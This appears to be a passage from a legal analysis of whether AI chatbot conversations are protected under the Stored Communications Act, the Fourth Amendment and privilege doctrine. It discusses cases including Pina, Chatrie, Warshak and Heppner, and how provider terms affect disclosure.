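A direct message is a better comparison, but it has a human recipient, who might show it to the police or post it online. Twitter warned its users about this, and the defendants in *Hunter* based their argument on it. An ordinary AI chat has no such recipient, so in that respect it is more private. A draft that the user never sends might be a closer match.

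Sciarrino's phrase "a private chat" referred to people talking to each other in 2012, so it supports protection for AI conversations only by analogy.

### Chats that the user publishes

Some AI services let users create a link that anyone can open to read a conversation. If a user posts that link on a public Twitter account, the conversation is much like a tweet. The user chose to make it public, and under *Hunter* that choice would count as consent to disclosure.

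The case is harder when the user sends the link to only one friend. The 1986 House report suggests that people may conclude something is public if the way to reach it is widely known and they meet no password request, warning or other sign of intended privacy. A private link usually has no password, but it is not widely known either, and a long, random web address that only one friend has received works much like a password. Such a chat probably remains restricted until the user or the friend spreads the link, but none of the three rulings decides this.

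If the friend publishes the link without asking, a court applying *Hunter* would have good reason to find that the user has still not consented. The court in *Hunter* looked at the settings the user had chosen and did not treat the risk that a recipient would copy a post as consent. The justices also agreed with Google that a user does not consent when a hacker makes a post public.

The outcome is less certain when a user publishes a chat by mistake. The House report refers to a user who has a "reasonable basis for knowing" that the public can read the communication. A clear notice beside the share button would provide that basis. If the service said only that it was creating a link, and search engines then listed the page, the user would have a stronger argument that they had no such basis. Deleting a link raises the question about withdrawn consent that *Hunter* left open.

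Even when consent is clear, it should cover only what the user published. On Twitter, an account's tweets were either all public or all protected, but Facebook users could choose an audience for each post. Share links are more like Facebook posts because users choose which conversations to share. Someone who publishes one conversation has not consented to disclosing the others, and a court should not treat the public link as a reason to order disclosure of the whole account.

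### Does the company count as the audience?

The best reply to this is that an ordinary chat has a recipient, the AI company. Twitter carries a direct message from one person to another, but an AI company's system has to process every prompt to answer it. A court can order the recipient of a letter to produce it, even if the letter was never published. On this view, the AI company is in the same position as that recipient.

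*Miller* gives the reply some support because the bank in that case received the customer's checks and used them in its own business. The California Court of Appeal's 2024 ruling also gives it some support, holding that Meta and Snap fall outside the SCA because they can use their customers' information for their own purposes. An AI company that reads chats to improve its models looks similar. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has asked the California Supreme Court to overrule that decision, arguing that users can reasonably expect providers not to disclose their messages even though the providers have access to them.

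The reply depends on equating processing by a company's software with disclosure to a person who is free to repeat it. This is hard to reconcile with *Warshak*, which required a warrant for email even though providers' computers store and process it. The reply is stronger for AI than for email because the user wants the company's system to respond, not just deliver a message. But the user may still see the system as a tool and may not know that an employee could read the conversation.

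The SCA allows a provider to disclose a message with the consent of its intended recipient. If the AI company is the intended recipient of every prompt, it could consent itself, and the statute's ban on voluntary disclosure would do little to protect chats.

Even if a court accepted the reply, it would be treating chats like bank records, not tweets. It would be ordering disclosure because the user had confided in a company, which is a much broader reason than having spoken to the public. Sciarrino's own opinions show the difficulty with that reason. In April, he relied partly on Harris having sent his words to Twitter. But people send their direct messages to Twitter too, and in June he wrote that those would need a warrant.

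## Does the Stored Communications Act cover AI conversations?

In the cases about Twitter and Facebook posts, hardly anyone disputed that the companies were providers covered by the SCA. Whether AI companies are covered is an open question. Donovan Estrada, a Denver litigator, wrote in Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) that no reported decision had squarely addressed whether a one-on-one conversation with a chatbot is a protected electronic communication. He and several other specialists think courts will probably decide that it is. Their argument is strong on whether a prompt counts as contents but weaker on whether an AI company is the kind of provider the SCA covers, particularly if the company may use the chats for its own purposes.

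### Is a prompt "contents"?

The SCA protects the contents of an "electronic communication". The U.S. Code defines that term as almost any transfer of writing, images, sounds or data over an electronic system, and does not require a person at the other end. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) use this definition to argue that information can qualify "even if there is no second party or communicant" (quoted in slides from a Stanford course). Pell is a former federal prosecutor, and Salgado was Google's director of law enforcement and information security for 13 years. They argue that Congress knew in 1986 that people would upload data purely to store it or have a computer process it. A prompt to an AI service is a modern example.

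Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, adds that courts have applied the same definition to websites for over 20 years, readily treating the data exchanged when someone visits a website as electronic communications. Courts have disagreed more about which parts of these exchanges are contents, but search queries and information typed into website forms have qualified. It would be odd to protect the words "eviction notice Ohio" in a search box but not three paragraphs about the same eviction in a chatbot.

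Estrada also compares prompts to search queries, but the case he cites is weaker support. In *Frank v. Gaos* (2019), users sued Google for passing their search queries to other websites. He infers from the settlement that queries count as protected contents, though companies settle for many reasons. The Supreme Court sent the case back over whether the users had suffered an injury that entitled them to sue, and did not decide whether queries are protected contents.

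The case for treating prompts as contents is strong even without *Gaos*. Pfefferkorn would also treat the model's replies as contents, but these raise a separate problem because the user did not write them.

### Is a chatbot an ECS?

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) restricts disclosure only by providers of an electronic communication service (ECS) or a remote computing service (RCS). A chatbot fits the literal definition of an ECS because the user sends a prompt and receives a reply. Estrada reads the definition this way, and Pfefferkorn concludes that AI companies are ECS providers, RCS providers or both.

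The comparison with websites is less helpful here, because a website's owner may not be an ECS even though the data passing between a browser and the website is an electronic communication. In *Crowley v. CyberSource* (2001), a federal court in California held that Amazon was not an ECS, even though customers communicated with it online. A federal court in New York reached the same conclusion about the airline JetBlue in 2005. On this view, the internet provider that carries the data is the ECS, and the website's owner is just the other party to the communication. If receiving messages were enough, nearly every business with a contact form would be an ECS.

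An AI company could reply that JetBlue sells flights through a website, while the conversation itself is the AI company's product. That difference is real but may not be enough, because the judges focused on who transmits the data, and an AI company depends on internet providers for that just as an airline does. The argument is much easier to make for a group chat inside an AI app, where the company passes messages between people.

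A second difficulty is that an ECS has to protect contents only while they are being delivered or stored as a backup. Delivering a prompt takes a few seconds at most. After that, the company keeps the conversation so that the user can return to it. This may be the only copy, so it may not count as a backup.

In *Crispin*, Judge Morrow treated Facebook and MySpace as ECS providers for private messages the recipient had not opened, and as RCS providers for messages the recipient had opened and kept. A saved chat resembles an opened message, because the user wrote half of it and has usually read the rest. The RCS definition therefore looks more promising for AI companies, though they could also try to qualify as ECS providers, since other courts have accepted opened messages as backup copies.

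### Is it an RCS?

The RCS definition covers processing as well as storage. When Congress wrote it, a business without a powerful computer might send its payroll to an outside company for processing. A chatbot similarly processes a user's text on the company's machines, returns the result and often stores both the text and the result.

*Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes a 2026 panel at a conference for privacy professionals. The panelists agreed that many chatbots are probably both an electronic communication service and a remote computing service, but acknowledged that the statute's "technical and outdated definitions" could lead a court to disagree. Perkins Coie has defended Meta's claim that the SCA covers it, so the firm had little reason to exaggerate that risk.

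The biggest obstacle to coverage is that a remote computing service (RCS) must hold the contents "solely" to store or process them for the customer, and must not be authorized to access them for other services.

Generating a reply is plainly processing for the customer, and keeping the chat history is storage. Using the conversation to train a future model is much harder to describe that way, because it mainly benefits the company and its other users. The same is true of using it to choose advertisements. An employee's review of a conversation for signs of danger falls in between, since the company might call it part of running the service safely. A provider could argue that training is not a "service" at all, and so not another service, but it would still have to explain how it holds the chats "solely" for the customer.

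The answer could therefore differ from one account to another. Suppose an AI company offers three arrangements:

- A business customer has a contract under which the company may use its chats only to provide the service.
- An individual has turned off training in the settings, but the company may still review chats for other reasons.
- Another individual has left the default settings on, and the company may train on everything.

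On a strict reading, the first customer's chats meet the condition and the third's do not. Whether the second's do depends on what the company may still do with them. The outcome could differ in this way even if all three customers typed the same prompt into the same model.

### A California court's answer for Meta and Snap

In *Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2024), often called *Pina*, the California Court of Appeal accepted this argument against Snap and Meta. Adrian Pina was awaiting trial on a charge of murdering his brother Samuel. His lawyers subpoenaed both companies for two years of posts and messages from Samuel's accounts, hoping to find evidence that Samuel was violent. They had already found videos of fights on Samuel's phone.

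The prosecutor did not oppose the request, but she would not seek the material herself and accused Pina of a "fishing expedition". The trial judge was troubled by how one-sided this was. He asked the companies' lawyers whether they would have resisted if the police had wanted the same information, and they said they would have complied with a valid warrant.

The Court of Appeal held that Snap and Meta were outside the SCA because of their "ability to access and use their customers' information". It quoted Facebook's terms of service, under which Meta uses personal data to choose advertisements. It also quoted a policy under which Meta's systems automatically process what users write, including in messages.

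The argument came from an earlier case, *Facebook v. Superior Court* (2020), usually called *Touchstone*. The California Supreme Court did not decide it, but then-Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye explored it in a separate opinion. She called the condition on the RCS ban "hardly a model of clarity".

Pina won this point, but the Court of Appeal ordered the companies to give the messages to the trial judge rather than to him. The judge would then decide what was relevant to Pina's defense. The court thought this procedure greatly reduced any harm to privacy, and it gave little weight to Samuel's own privacy because he was dead.

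This reasoning could easily apply to a company that trains on its users' chats. Meta analyzes messages to improve its services and sell advertising, while an AI company may use the text itself to build its next product.

A commentary on the legal site Lawfare called the *Pina* decision "sweeping" and urged the California Supreme Court to reverse it and Congress to update the SCA. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla joined the EFF's brief opposing the decision. Snap and Meta argued that the statute is "not ambiguous", according to MLex's *Snap, Meta say defense lawyers, professors misinterpret Stored Communications Act* (2025), and told the justices that every court to address the question had held that the SCA prevents disclosure of "covered electronic communications" in response to a subpoena.

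Calling these communications "covered" assumes the point in dispute, because Pina argued that they were not. The California Supreme Court had also said in *Touchstone* that it had only assumed in *Hunter* that Facebook was an ECS or RCS. The critics have a stronger argument about the consequences. Many large online services reserve some right to use what their customers store, so a strict reading would exclude much of the internet from a law that Congress meant to cover it.

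The California Supreme Court agreed to review *Pina*, which left the Court of Appeal's opinion with only persuasive value. Snap and Meta were still filing arguments in the Supreme Court in April 2025. Anyone relying on the opinion should first check whether the Supreme Court has ruled, because its decision would replace the opinion. Even that decision would not bind federal judges, who interpret the SCA for themselves.

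### What did Judge Corley decide about ChatGPT?

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in California. The defendants wanted the court to keep the shooter's ChatGPT logs sealed from the public.

On December 3, 2026, District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused the defendants' request to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations secret, according to a Canadian Press report published by CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Because the public normally has access to court records, the defendants had to give specific and compelling reasons for secrecy, and Corley found that they had not. She called a "blanket" request "particularly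 inappropriate" when the media had already reported many of the conversations.

OpenAI offered three legal reasons, and Corley rejected each:

- **The police investigation.** The Royal Canadian Mounted Police had not asked the court to seal anything.
- **British Columbia's privacy law.** Corley considered OpenAI's reference to it "vague". The province itself opposed sealing, and no person or body there had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more since the parties filed the requests.
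- **The SCA.** OpenAI had not shown that the statute applies to ChatGPT.

She did allow narrow redactions the plaintiffs had requested, including for conversations with "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons. The parties have 14 days to meet about a narrower plan for sealing those conversations. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to someone who identified as a struggling minor are central to the lawsuits. She ordered the release of the rest on December 8.

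In *Pina*, the companies used the SCA to resist handing over messages. OpenAI used it here to keep the public from reading messages that its opponents already had, so Corley's finding is a poor guide to whether a provider can refuse a subpoena. The SCA restricts what a provider divulges but has no rule on when courts should seal their files, so OpenAI might have lost even if it had proved that the Act covers ChatGPT.

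The finding also depends on the burden of proof. OpenAI had to justify sealing because it asked for it, so Corley could rule against it if the question remained in doubt, without finding that ChatGPT falls outside the SCA. In another case, OpenAI could submit evidence about how it stores chats and what its contracts let it do with them, and a judge could reach a different result. An AI company that never trains on its customers' chats would have an even stronger argument.

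Corley's order does not bind other judges, but it is a warning to AI companies. She expected OpenAI to demonstrate that the SCA applies, whereas courts had long assumed that it applied to Facebook. The district attorney in *Pina* had asked for the same proof from Snap and Meta, arguing that they had not presented enough evidence that they were an ECS or RCS.

### How have courts handled demands to AI companies?

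Prosecutors have mostly behaved as if the SCA covers AI companies. A Homeland Security agent applying for the 2025 warrant to OpenAI cited the SCA's rules for an ECS, for an RCS and for non-content records, without choosing between them. Pfefferkorn suggests treating this as a concession by the federal government, but she admits the agent may have copied this wording from a template. She also describes an FBI warrant to xAI for a suspect's prompts to its Grok chatbot. That warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown.

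A judge has allowed at least one warrant for AI chat records over the user's objection. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) describes *United States v. Kim*, a securities fraud case in Manhattan in which the government obtained a warrant to OpenAI for the defendant's ChatGPT records. He said he had used AI tools for "case-related research" and argued that the search would expose his defense strategy. In June 2026, the judge refused to quash the warrant. She did not decide whether the material was privileged (legally protected from disclosure), and left him free to claim privilege over specific items later.

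A column for the legal news site Above the Law discusses a "recent case" that is probably *Kim*. Legal Tech Monitor introduced the column with a warning that the government can use an SCA warrant to force an AI provider to produce conversations. The warning fairly describes what prosecutors do, but *Kim* did not settle whether OpenAI is an ECS or RCS, because the argument in that case was about privilege.

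A New York civil case, *Assini v. Hayward*, came closer to the question. The plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI, which was not a party, for the prompts and outputs that a self-represented defendant had used to write court papers. If the SCA covers ChatGPT, OpenAI could not lawfully have produced the prompts without consent or another exception. But Lewis Brisbois' *Subpoena For AI Prompts Of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied* (2026) reports that the judge quashed the subpoena on June 4, 2026 for a different reason, treating the material as work product, the protected preparation that a party or lawyer does for a lawsuit. That protection would not cover chats that have nothing to do with litigation.

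### What depends on the answer?

| Situation | If the SCA covers the chats | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A civil litigant subpoenas an AI company that is not a party | The company may not disclose contents without consent or another exception | Ordinary limits on subpoenas, such as relevance, burden and privilege |
| A criminal defendant subpoenas the company | The same ban | Ordinary limits, with a judge perhaps reviewing the material first, as in *Pina* |
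| Prosecutors demand the chats | A warrant for contents in an ECS's electronic storage for 180 days or less; otherwise the text also allows a subpoena or 2703(d) order with notice | No minimum under the SCA, though the Constitution or state law may require a warrant |
| The company wants to volunteer the chats to the police | Only under a listed exception, such as an emergency | Only its own promises and other privacy laws stand in the way |

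The first row matters most in ordinary lawsuits. Even if the SCA applies, a litigant can still demand the chats from an opponent who wrote them. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a federal court held that the city controlled text messages stored by its pager company because the city had a contractual right to ask for them. In *Al Noaimi v. Zaid* (2012), another federal court ordered a litigant to consent to the release of his emails. Estrada expects courts to treat chatbot histories the same way, since users can usually log in and export them.

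This works only when the user is a party to the lawsuit. If the useful conversation belongs to a witness or someone who has died, the SCA may leave no practical way to get it. Pina had that problem when he sought his brother's messages.

SCA coverage would change less for prosecutors than it first appears. Pfefferkorn concludes that if the SCA applies, the government must "get a warrant". The statute's text is less protective, because an AI company fits the RCS definition better and the statute does not require a warrant for contents held by an RCS. In practice, *Warshak* and company policy would make it hard for a prosecutor to get those contents without one. Pfefferkorn notes that OpenAI requires "a valid warrant or equivalent" for users' content. xAI is less clear, asking for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

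If the SCA does not apply, users lose even those weaker protections. The requirement that a company hold data "solely" for the customer also appears in the section on government demands, so a company that fails it under one section also fails it under the other. State law may fill part of the gap. A California statute, for example, requires state and local authorities to get a warrant before they compel a provider to turn over contents. Elsewhere, users would depend heavily on the Fourth Amendment and on whether the company chose to fight the demand.

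Congress could settle most of this. Pell and Salgado propose a single warrant requirement for all contents and a definition of "processing services" that suits modern technology. They believe current law already covers prompts, but a new definition would make it much harder for a court to disagree. Representatives DelBene and Davidson introduced the *Email Privacy Act* (2026) on May 22 to update protections for communications stored by third-party providers. Requiring a warrant for older messages would not be enough to protect chatbot users if the definitions of a provider stayed the same.

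### Does the EU's e-Evidence Regulation reach chatbots?

Other laws also depend on what counts as a provider. Pervaiz points out that the ECS and RCS definitions shape Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs the collection of foreigners' communications from American companies. The definitions have also influenced international agreements on access to data, including the Budapest Convention on cybercrime.

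The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 18, 2026, lets authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce data for a criminal case. A judge must approve orders for the content of conversations. The regulation covers online services that let users communicate with each other, which an ordinary chatbot does not do. It also covers services that store or process data for users if storage is a "defining component" of the service. A chatbot that saves conversations, files and memories has a good chance of meeting that test, but one that deletes each conversation when it ends probably does not. An American AI company that received such an order would have to determine whether the SCA forbids it to comply, which depends on the SCA's own unsettled definitions.

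## Does agreeing to a provider's terms give up the user's protection?

Almost everyone who uses an AI service has clicked to accept terms that let the company disclose data when the law requires it. In the WikiLeaks case, Magistrate Judge Buchanan treated a similar click as an agreement to turn over IP addresses "and more". Whether a click gives up anything in a chat log depends on what "consent" means, and lawyers use the word for three different things:

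- Accepting a company's terms. A court may treat this as evidence that the user could not reasonably expect privacy, which matters when the government wants data without a warrant.
- Lawful consent under the Stored Communications Act (SCA). This is permission for a provider to release contents it would otherwise have to withhold.
- Court-ordered consent. A judge orders a party to a lawsuit to give the provider that permission.

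### Do the terms permit disclosure under the SCA?

The SCA lets a provider disclose contents with the "lawful consent" of the sender or an intended recipient. If the provider is a remote computing service, the subscriber can consent too. An employer that pays for its staff's chatbot accounts may be the subscriber, and could then consent to the disclosure of conversations that its employees wrote.

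A company's terms typically let it disclose data to comply with legal process. If that clause counted as consent to every subpoena, the SCA's ban on disclosing contents would protect almost nobody, because nearly every provider has such a clause. That reading would also be circular, because the SCA forbids a covered provider to obey a civil subpoena for contents, so the company has no legal duty to comply that could trigger the clause.

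In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2008), a federal judge in New York found that nothing in YouTube's terms of use gave it permission to show the copyright owners suing it the videos that users had marked as private. The copyright owners had argued that users consented to this disclosure through the terms.

Users can give lawful consent by doing something more specific, such as signing a release for an account or, under *Hunter*, making a post public.

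### Can a court order the user to consent?

Agreeing to a provider's terms can give up the user's protection if the user is a party to the lawsuit. The leading case is *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008). The son of a murdered woman accused the city of obstructing the investigation and wanted text messages that officials had sent on city pagers. As Colorado Lawyer explains, a party must produce everything in its possession, custody or control. Detroit's contract entitled it to ask the pager company for the messages, so the court ordered the city to authorize their release.

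A federal court in Kansas applied the same reasoning to a litigant's email account in *Al Noaimi v. Zaid* (2012).

Consent given under a court order is barely voluntary, since a party who refuses can face penalties. The best defense of such an order is that the party already had to produce the messages, so the order only changes who copies them. That defense is weaker if the order covers more than the party had to produce.

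For chat logs, courts should rarely need such an order. Users can usually export their own conversations, which lets the user's lawyer remove irrelevant or privileged material first, whereas an authorization sent to the provider could release the entire account. An authorization makes more sense when the user has lost access or the other side has good reason to think the export is incomplete.

### What *Warshak* and *Carpenter* established

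When the government seeks user data, prosecutors argue that a user who let a company collect it by accepting the terms shared it voluntarily, so under the third-party doctrine the Fourth Amendment does not protect it.

In *Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit rejected that argument for the contents of emails. Federal agents investigating Steven Warshak's supplement business for fraud had used a subpoena and a 2703(d) order to obtain about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider, NuVox. The court held that they needed a warrant. It also held the SCA unconstitutional to the extent that it lets the government obtain email contents without one, as Suarez and Mieczkowski point out in their article on chat logs.

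NuVox's terms allowed it to access subscribers' information to run and protect its service. The judges did not think this was enough to defeat Warshak's expectation of privacy, but they wrote that it might be enough if a provider told subscribers it intended to "audit, inspect, and monitor" their email. They also distinguished NuVox, an intermediary between Warshak and the people he wrote to, from the bank in *Miller*, which had received its customer's checks in order to use them. Both points could weaken AI users' claims to privacy.

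*Carpenter*, the 2018 Supreme Court case on cellphone location, concerned records rather than contents. Police investigating a string of store robberies had obtained records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone connected to, an average of 101 times a day. The Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine because a detailed record of someone's movements reveals far more than bank slips or dialed numbers, and because phones contact towers automatically, so people do not meaningfully choose to share that record. The Court called its decision narrow and did not decide whether the government needs a warrant for less than a week of data.

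That left it unclear whether someone who actively turns on a service is protected. Typing a prompt is a deliberate act, unlike a phone's automatic contact with cell towers.

### What did *Chatrie* decide?

The U.S. Supreme Court answered this question on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witness accounts and camera footage showed him approaching from a nearby church, apparently talking on a phone, but the police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to disclose whose phones were at a particular place.

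Google could answer because of a feature called Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. More than 500 million people had turned it on. The search proceeded in three steps:

1. Google gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during a one-hour period.
2. The police picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including outside the circle.
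3. The police picked three, and Google supplied their names. One was Okello Chatrie.

The Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining this data was a Fourth Amendment search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons.

#### Turning the feature on

The government argued that Chatrie had volunteered his location. Location History was off by default, and only about a third of Google account holders had turned it on.

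Kagan replied that Google had repeatedly urged people to enable the feature and had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. In those prompts, Google did not explain how often it would record their location, how precisely, or how the government might get the data. She also doubted that a constitutional right should depend on how many customers use a feature. The government had suggested that 80 percent usage would make the case much closer, and Kagan asked what would happen if a popular feature later lost its users.

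She argued more broadly that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something. Sending an email, uploading a photo and adding a calendar entry all put private material on a company's servers. In her view, people do not share information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

Justice Kagan's opinion gave little attention to Google's written terms. Justice Samuel Alito noted in dissent that Google had told users it could use their location for advertising and share it with law enforcement, but the majority still ruled for Chatrie. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes from Kagan's reasoning that users cannot give up constitutional protections by accepting an app's terms of service. The inference is fair, but the Court did not state it as a rule, and much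 of Kagan's argument concerned how Google had presented the choice.

#### Whose records?

Kagan also relied on how people used Location History. They looked up restaurants they had visited and could edit the entries, so it worked like a personal journal. She compared it to "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars", which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when a company stores them.

Gorsuch would have made ownership the only test. He thought the data was Chatrie's property and so one of the "effects" protected by the Fourth Amendment. Google's terms helped Chatrie on this theory. In them, Google called the data "your" information, let him edit, export or delete it, and promised to protect it from unauthorized access. Google's right to use the data for some purposes did not end Chatrie's ownership, just as handing car keys to a valet does not give the car away.

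MS NOW's *The Supreme Court stood up for privacy — but only to a point* criticizes Kagan for borrowing the language of ownership without adopting Gorsuch's rule. The article favors an approach that gives weight to users' contracts with providers. That would make users' rights more predictable, but it would let companies reduce those rights by rewriting the contract. Under Gorsuch's approach, a user whose terms gave the company full ownership of everything they typed might have no claim.

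#### The dissents and what comes next

Alito saw no real difference between Google and the bank in *Miller*. He reasoned that Chatrie had given Google his location in exchange for a service, that Google had used it for its own business, and that most account holders managed without the feature. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed that Chatrie had disclosed the data voluntarily. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of Alito's opinion on why the Court should not have decided the question. So only two justices endorsed the argument that Chatrie had given up his privacy by opting in.

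The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the Fourth Circuit, which must consider whether the police had probable cause at each step and whether the warrant was specific enough. Even if the warrant was defective, Chatrie may still lose, because courts often admit evidence that police obtained by relying on a warrant in good faith. The day after the ruling, the justices told two other courts to reconsider geofence cases in light of it, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026).

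### What remains of the WikiLeaks reasoning?

Buchanan's view that users give up their protection by clicking to accept a provider's terms is hard to defend after *Chatrie*. Chatrie had done more than accept a general privacy policy, because he had turned on the feature that produced the evidence.

District Judge O'Grady's reasoning is also much weaker now. He found that people disclose their IP addresses voluntarily because the internet cannot work without them. Kagan treated that kind of necessity as a reason to protect the user. She called the exposure of location data to Google "the automatic price of conventional cell-phone usage" and held that users had not truly shared the data.

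The result in the WikiLeaks case may survive on the narrower ground that IP addresses usually reveal little. *Chatrie* did not overrule *Smith v. Maryland*, the case on dialed phone numbers, and lower courts had often applied *Smith* to IP addresses. In *United States v. Edward Soybel* (2021), the Seventh Circuit held that a defendant had no more expectation of privacy in the addresses his computer connected to than in numbers dialed from a landline.

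But O'Grady had dismissed the users' worry about being tracked because IP addresses would reveal a precise location only when combined with other information. Google's Location History combined them with data from GPS, Wi-Fi and cell towers. The new ruling protects records of a phone's location even when they cover only two hours, and the Twitter order covered more than 13 months.

A court could still treat a plain login history as addressing information. The question is harder when a company turns those logins into a list of the user's locations, or when the government requests the logs to make one. AI providers keep the same kind of login records, so this question matters to their users even when nobody requests the chats.

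### Are prompts private papers?

*Chatrie* does not mention AI, and its holding concerns location. As of May 2026, according to a Congressional Research Service review, federal courts had not decided whether people can reasonably expect privacy in their chatbot histories. Suarez and Mieczkowski, writing in July after *Chatrie* was decided, noted that neither the Supreme Court nor their own federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, had settled the question.

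They argue that *Warshak* and *Chatrie* together protect prompts. *Warshak* establishes a privacy interest in what a person writes, and *Chatrie* answers the claim that the person gave up that interest by using a company's service. Neither case is enough alone, because *Warshak* binds only one circuit, and *Chatrie* involved location data, whereas a chat log does not track anyone's movements.

#### The case for protection

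Kagan had to explain why a log of map coordinates resembles a diary, but the resemblance is much easier to see in a chat log. The user wrote half of it, can usually return to it, and may have used it to think through a divorce or an illness. Kagan gave emails and documents as examples of material that plainly belongs to the user, and a long prompt has a lot in common with both.

The law firm WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* makes a similar prediction about cloud storage in general, suggesting that courts are more likely to protect material that users treat as their own or that reveals their personal activities. The privacy scholar Solove (2026) goes further in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, calling *Chatrie* the most important Fourth Amendment case of the century and saying that it dramatically curtails the third-party doctrine.

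*Chatrie* also weakens the argument that training removes the user's protection. Google used Location History to improve its apps and, as Alito stressed, to target advertising. The majority knew about these uses and still held that the police had conducted a search.

#### The case against

The government's best argument is that the user is addressing the AI company. Kagan wrote that Chatrie had not shared his data "in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it". Someone who asks a chatbot for advice does want the company's system to use the prompt.

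A comparison in Alito's dissent fits chatbots better than it fits Google Maps. He imagined a traveler who lets a travel agency keep a detailed record of his trips in exchange for suggestions about where to go, and lets it use the record to develop its business. Alito wrote that under 19th-century law, a grand jury could have subpoenaed the agency's records, and the traveler would have had no ground to object that this was an unlawful search. An AI company also gives advice based on what its customers tell it, and may use what they say to improve its product.

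State courts disagree about whether search queries, the closest existing comparison to AI chats, are private. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, according to Fallon, a lawyer writing about *Chatrie*. Two years earlier, Colorado's highest court found a privacy interest in search history under the state's constitution. *Kurtz* came before *Chatrie*, and a court might decide it differently now. But Alito thought search histories still fall squarely within the third-party doctrine, and the majority did not say otherwise.

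Scholars who accept strong protection for stored files may not extend it to data a company generates. Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, supported the government in *Chatrie*. He argued that people have Fourth Amendment rights in their "online virtual private lockers", but that Chatrie probably lacked the necessary control over his location records and had chosen to turn the feature on. A prompt looks more like something in a locker than a location record does, because the user composed it. But the comparison may not fit, since the company has to process every prompt.

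#### Does human review change the answer?

If employees may read a conversation, the user's position looks more like that of the bank customer in *Miller*. Such access is also closer to the monitoring that *Warshak* suggested might defeat an expectation of privacy.

But a limited right of access does not normally open a private space to everyone. A hotel guest expects a cleaner to enter the room, but the police still need a warrant to search it. Reviewers who see a small sample of chats, perhaps without names, are in a position similar to the cleaner's. The government's argument would be much stronger if a company clearly told users that its staff routinely read everything they typed.

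Prompts seem to deserve at least as much protection as the location data in *Chatrie*. Unlike an email provider, an AI company is the recipient of the user's messages, but using its product should not count as confiding in the company.

A lower court could still limit *Chatrie* to location data or to phones. Kagan wrote repeatedly about what people do on their cellphones, and Gorsuch asked whether she meant to exempt everything people share through smartphone apps from the third-party doctrine. But many people use chatbots on laptops, and it would be strange if a prompt lost its protection because it was typed on one.

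### Who has to respect the ruling?

Even if users won completely on this point, their chats could still end up in court. If obtaining prompts is a search, the government generally needs a warrant, which it can get by showing probable cause.

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it does not directly protect someone whose spouse or business partner demands their chats in a civil lawsuit. That person's main protections are the Stored Communications Act, the ordinary limits on discovery and the rules of privilege. When District Judge Sidney Stein remarked in the copyright litigation against OpenAI that users had voluntarily submitted their conversations to the company, he was ruling on civil discovery, so *Chatrie* does not overrule him.

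The decision may still have some influence on civil judges, who must weigh users' privacy when deciding how much a party must produce. A Supreme Court opinion that describes cloud-stored documents as the user's own makes it harder to treat that privacy interest as trivial.

### When do the terms affect privilege?

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Because the privilege depends on confidentiality, a provider's privacy terms matter more to it than to Fourth Amendment protection. Work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, has separate protection.

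In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) refused to protect a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Bradley Heppner, a former executive facing fraud charges, had given Claude information from his lawyers and used Claude to prepare documents for discussions with them. FBI agents searching his home found 31 documents recording those exchanges, according to Jones Day (2026). The government therefore did not have to ask Anthropic for them.

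The judge held that the conversations were not confidential. He pointed to Anthropic's privacy policy, which let the company use prompts and outputs for training and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. He also rejected work product protection because Heppner had not acted at his lawyers' direction, according to a summary by the law firm O'Melveny.

The provider's terms weakened Heppner's claim of privilege, but he would probably have lost even without them. Lawfare argues that the lack of an attorney-client relationship with the software was enough on its own to defeat the privilege. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the judge did not decide whether a different provider's privacy policy, a private AI tool or instructions from a lawyer would have changed the outcome.

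A federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a civil case. The judge held that a self-represented party's ChatGPT exchanges were protected as work product.

The two rulings can be reconciled. Heppner had lawyers but acted without them, while a party without a lawyer has to prepare the case alone. Also, sharing work product with an outsider usually ends its protection only if sharing makes the opponent likely to get it, so a provider's right to read the chats matters less.

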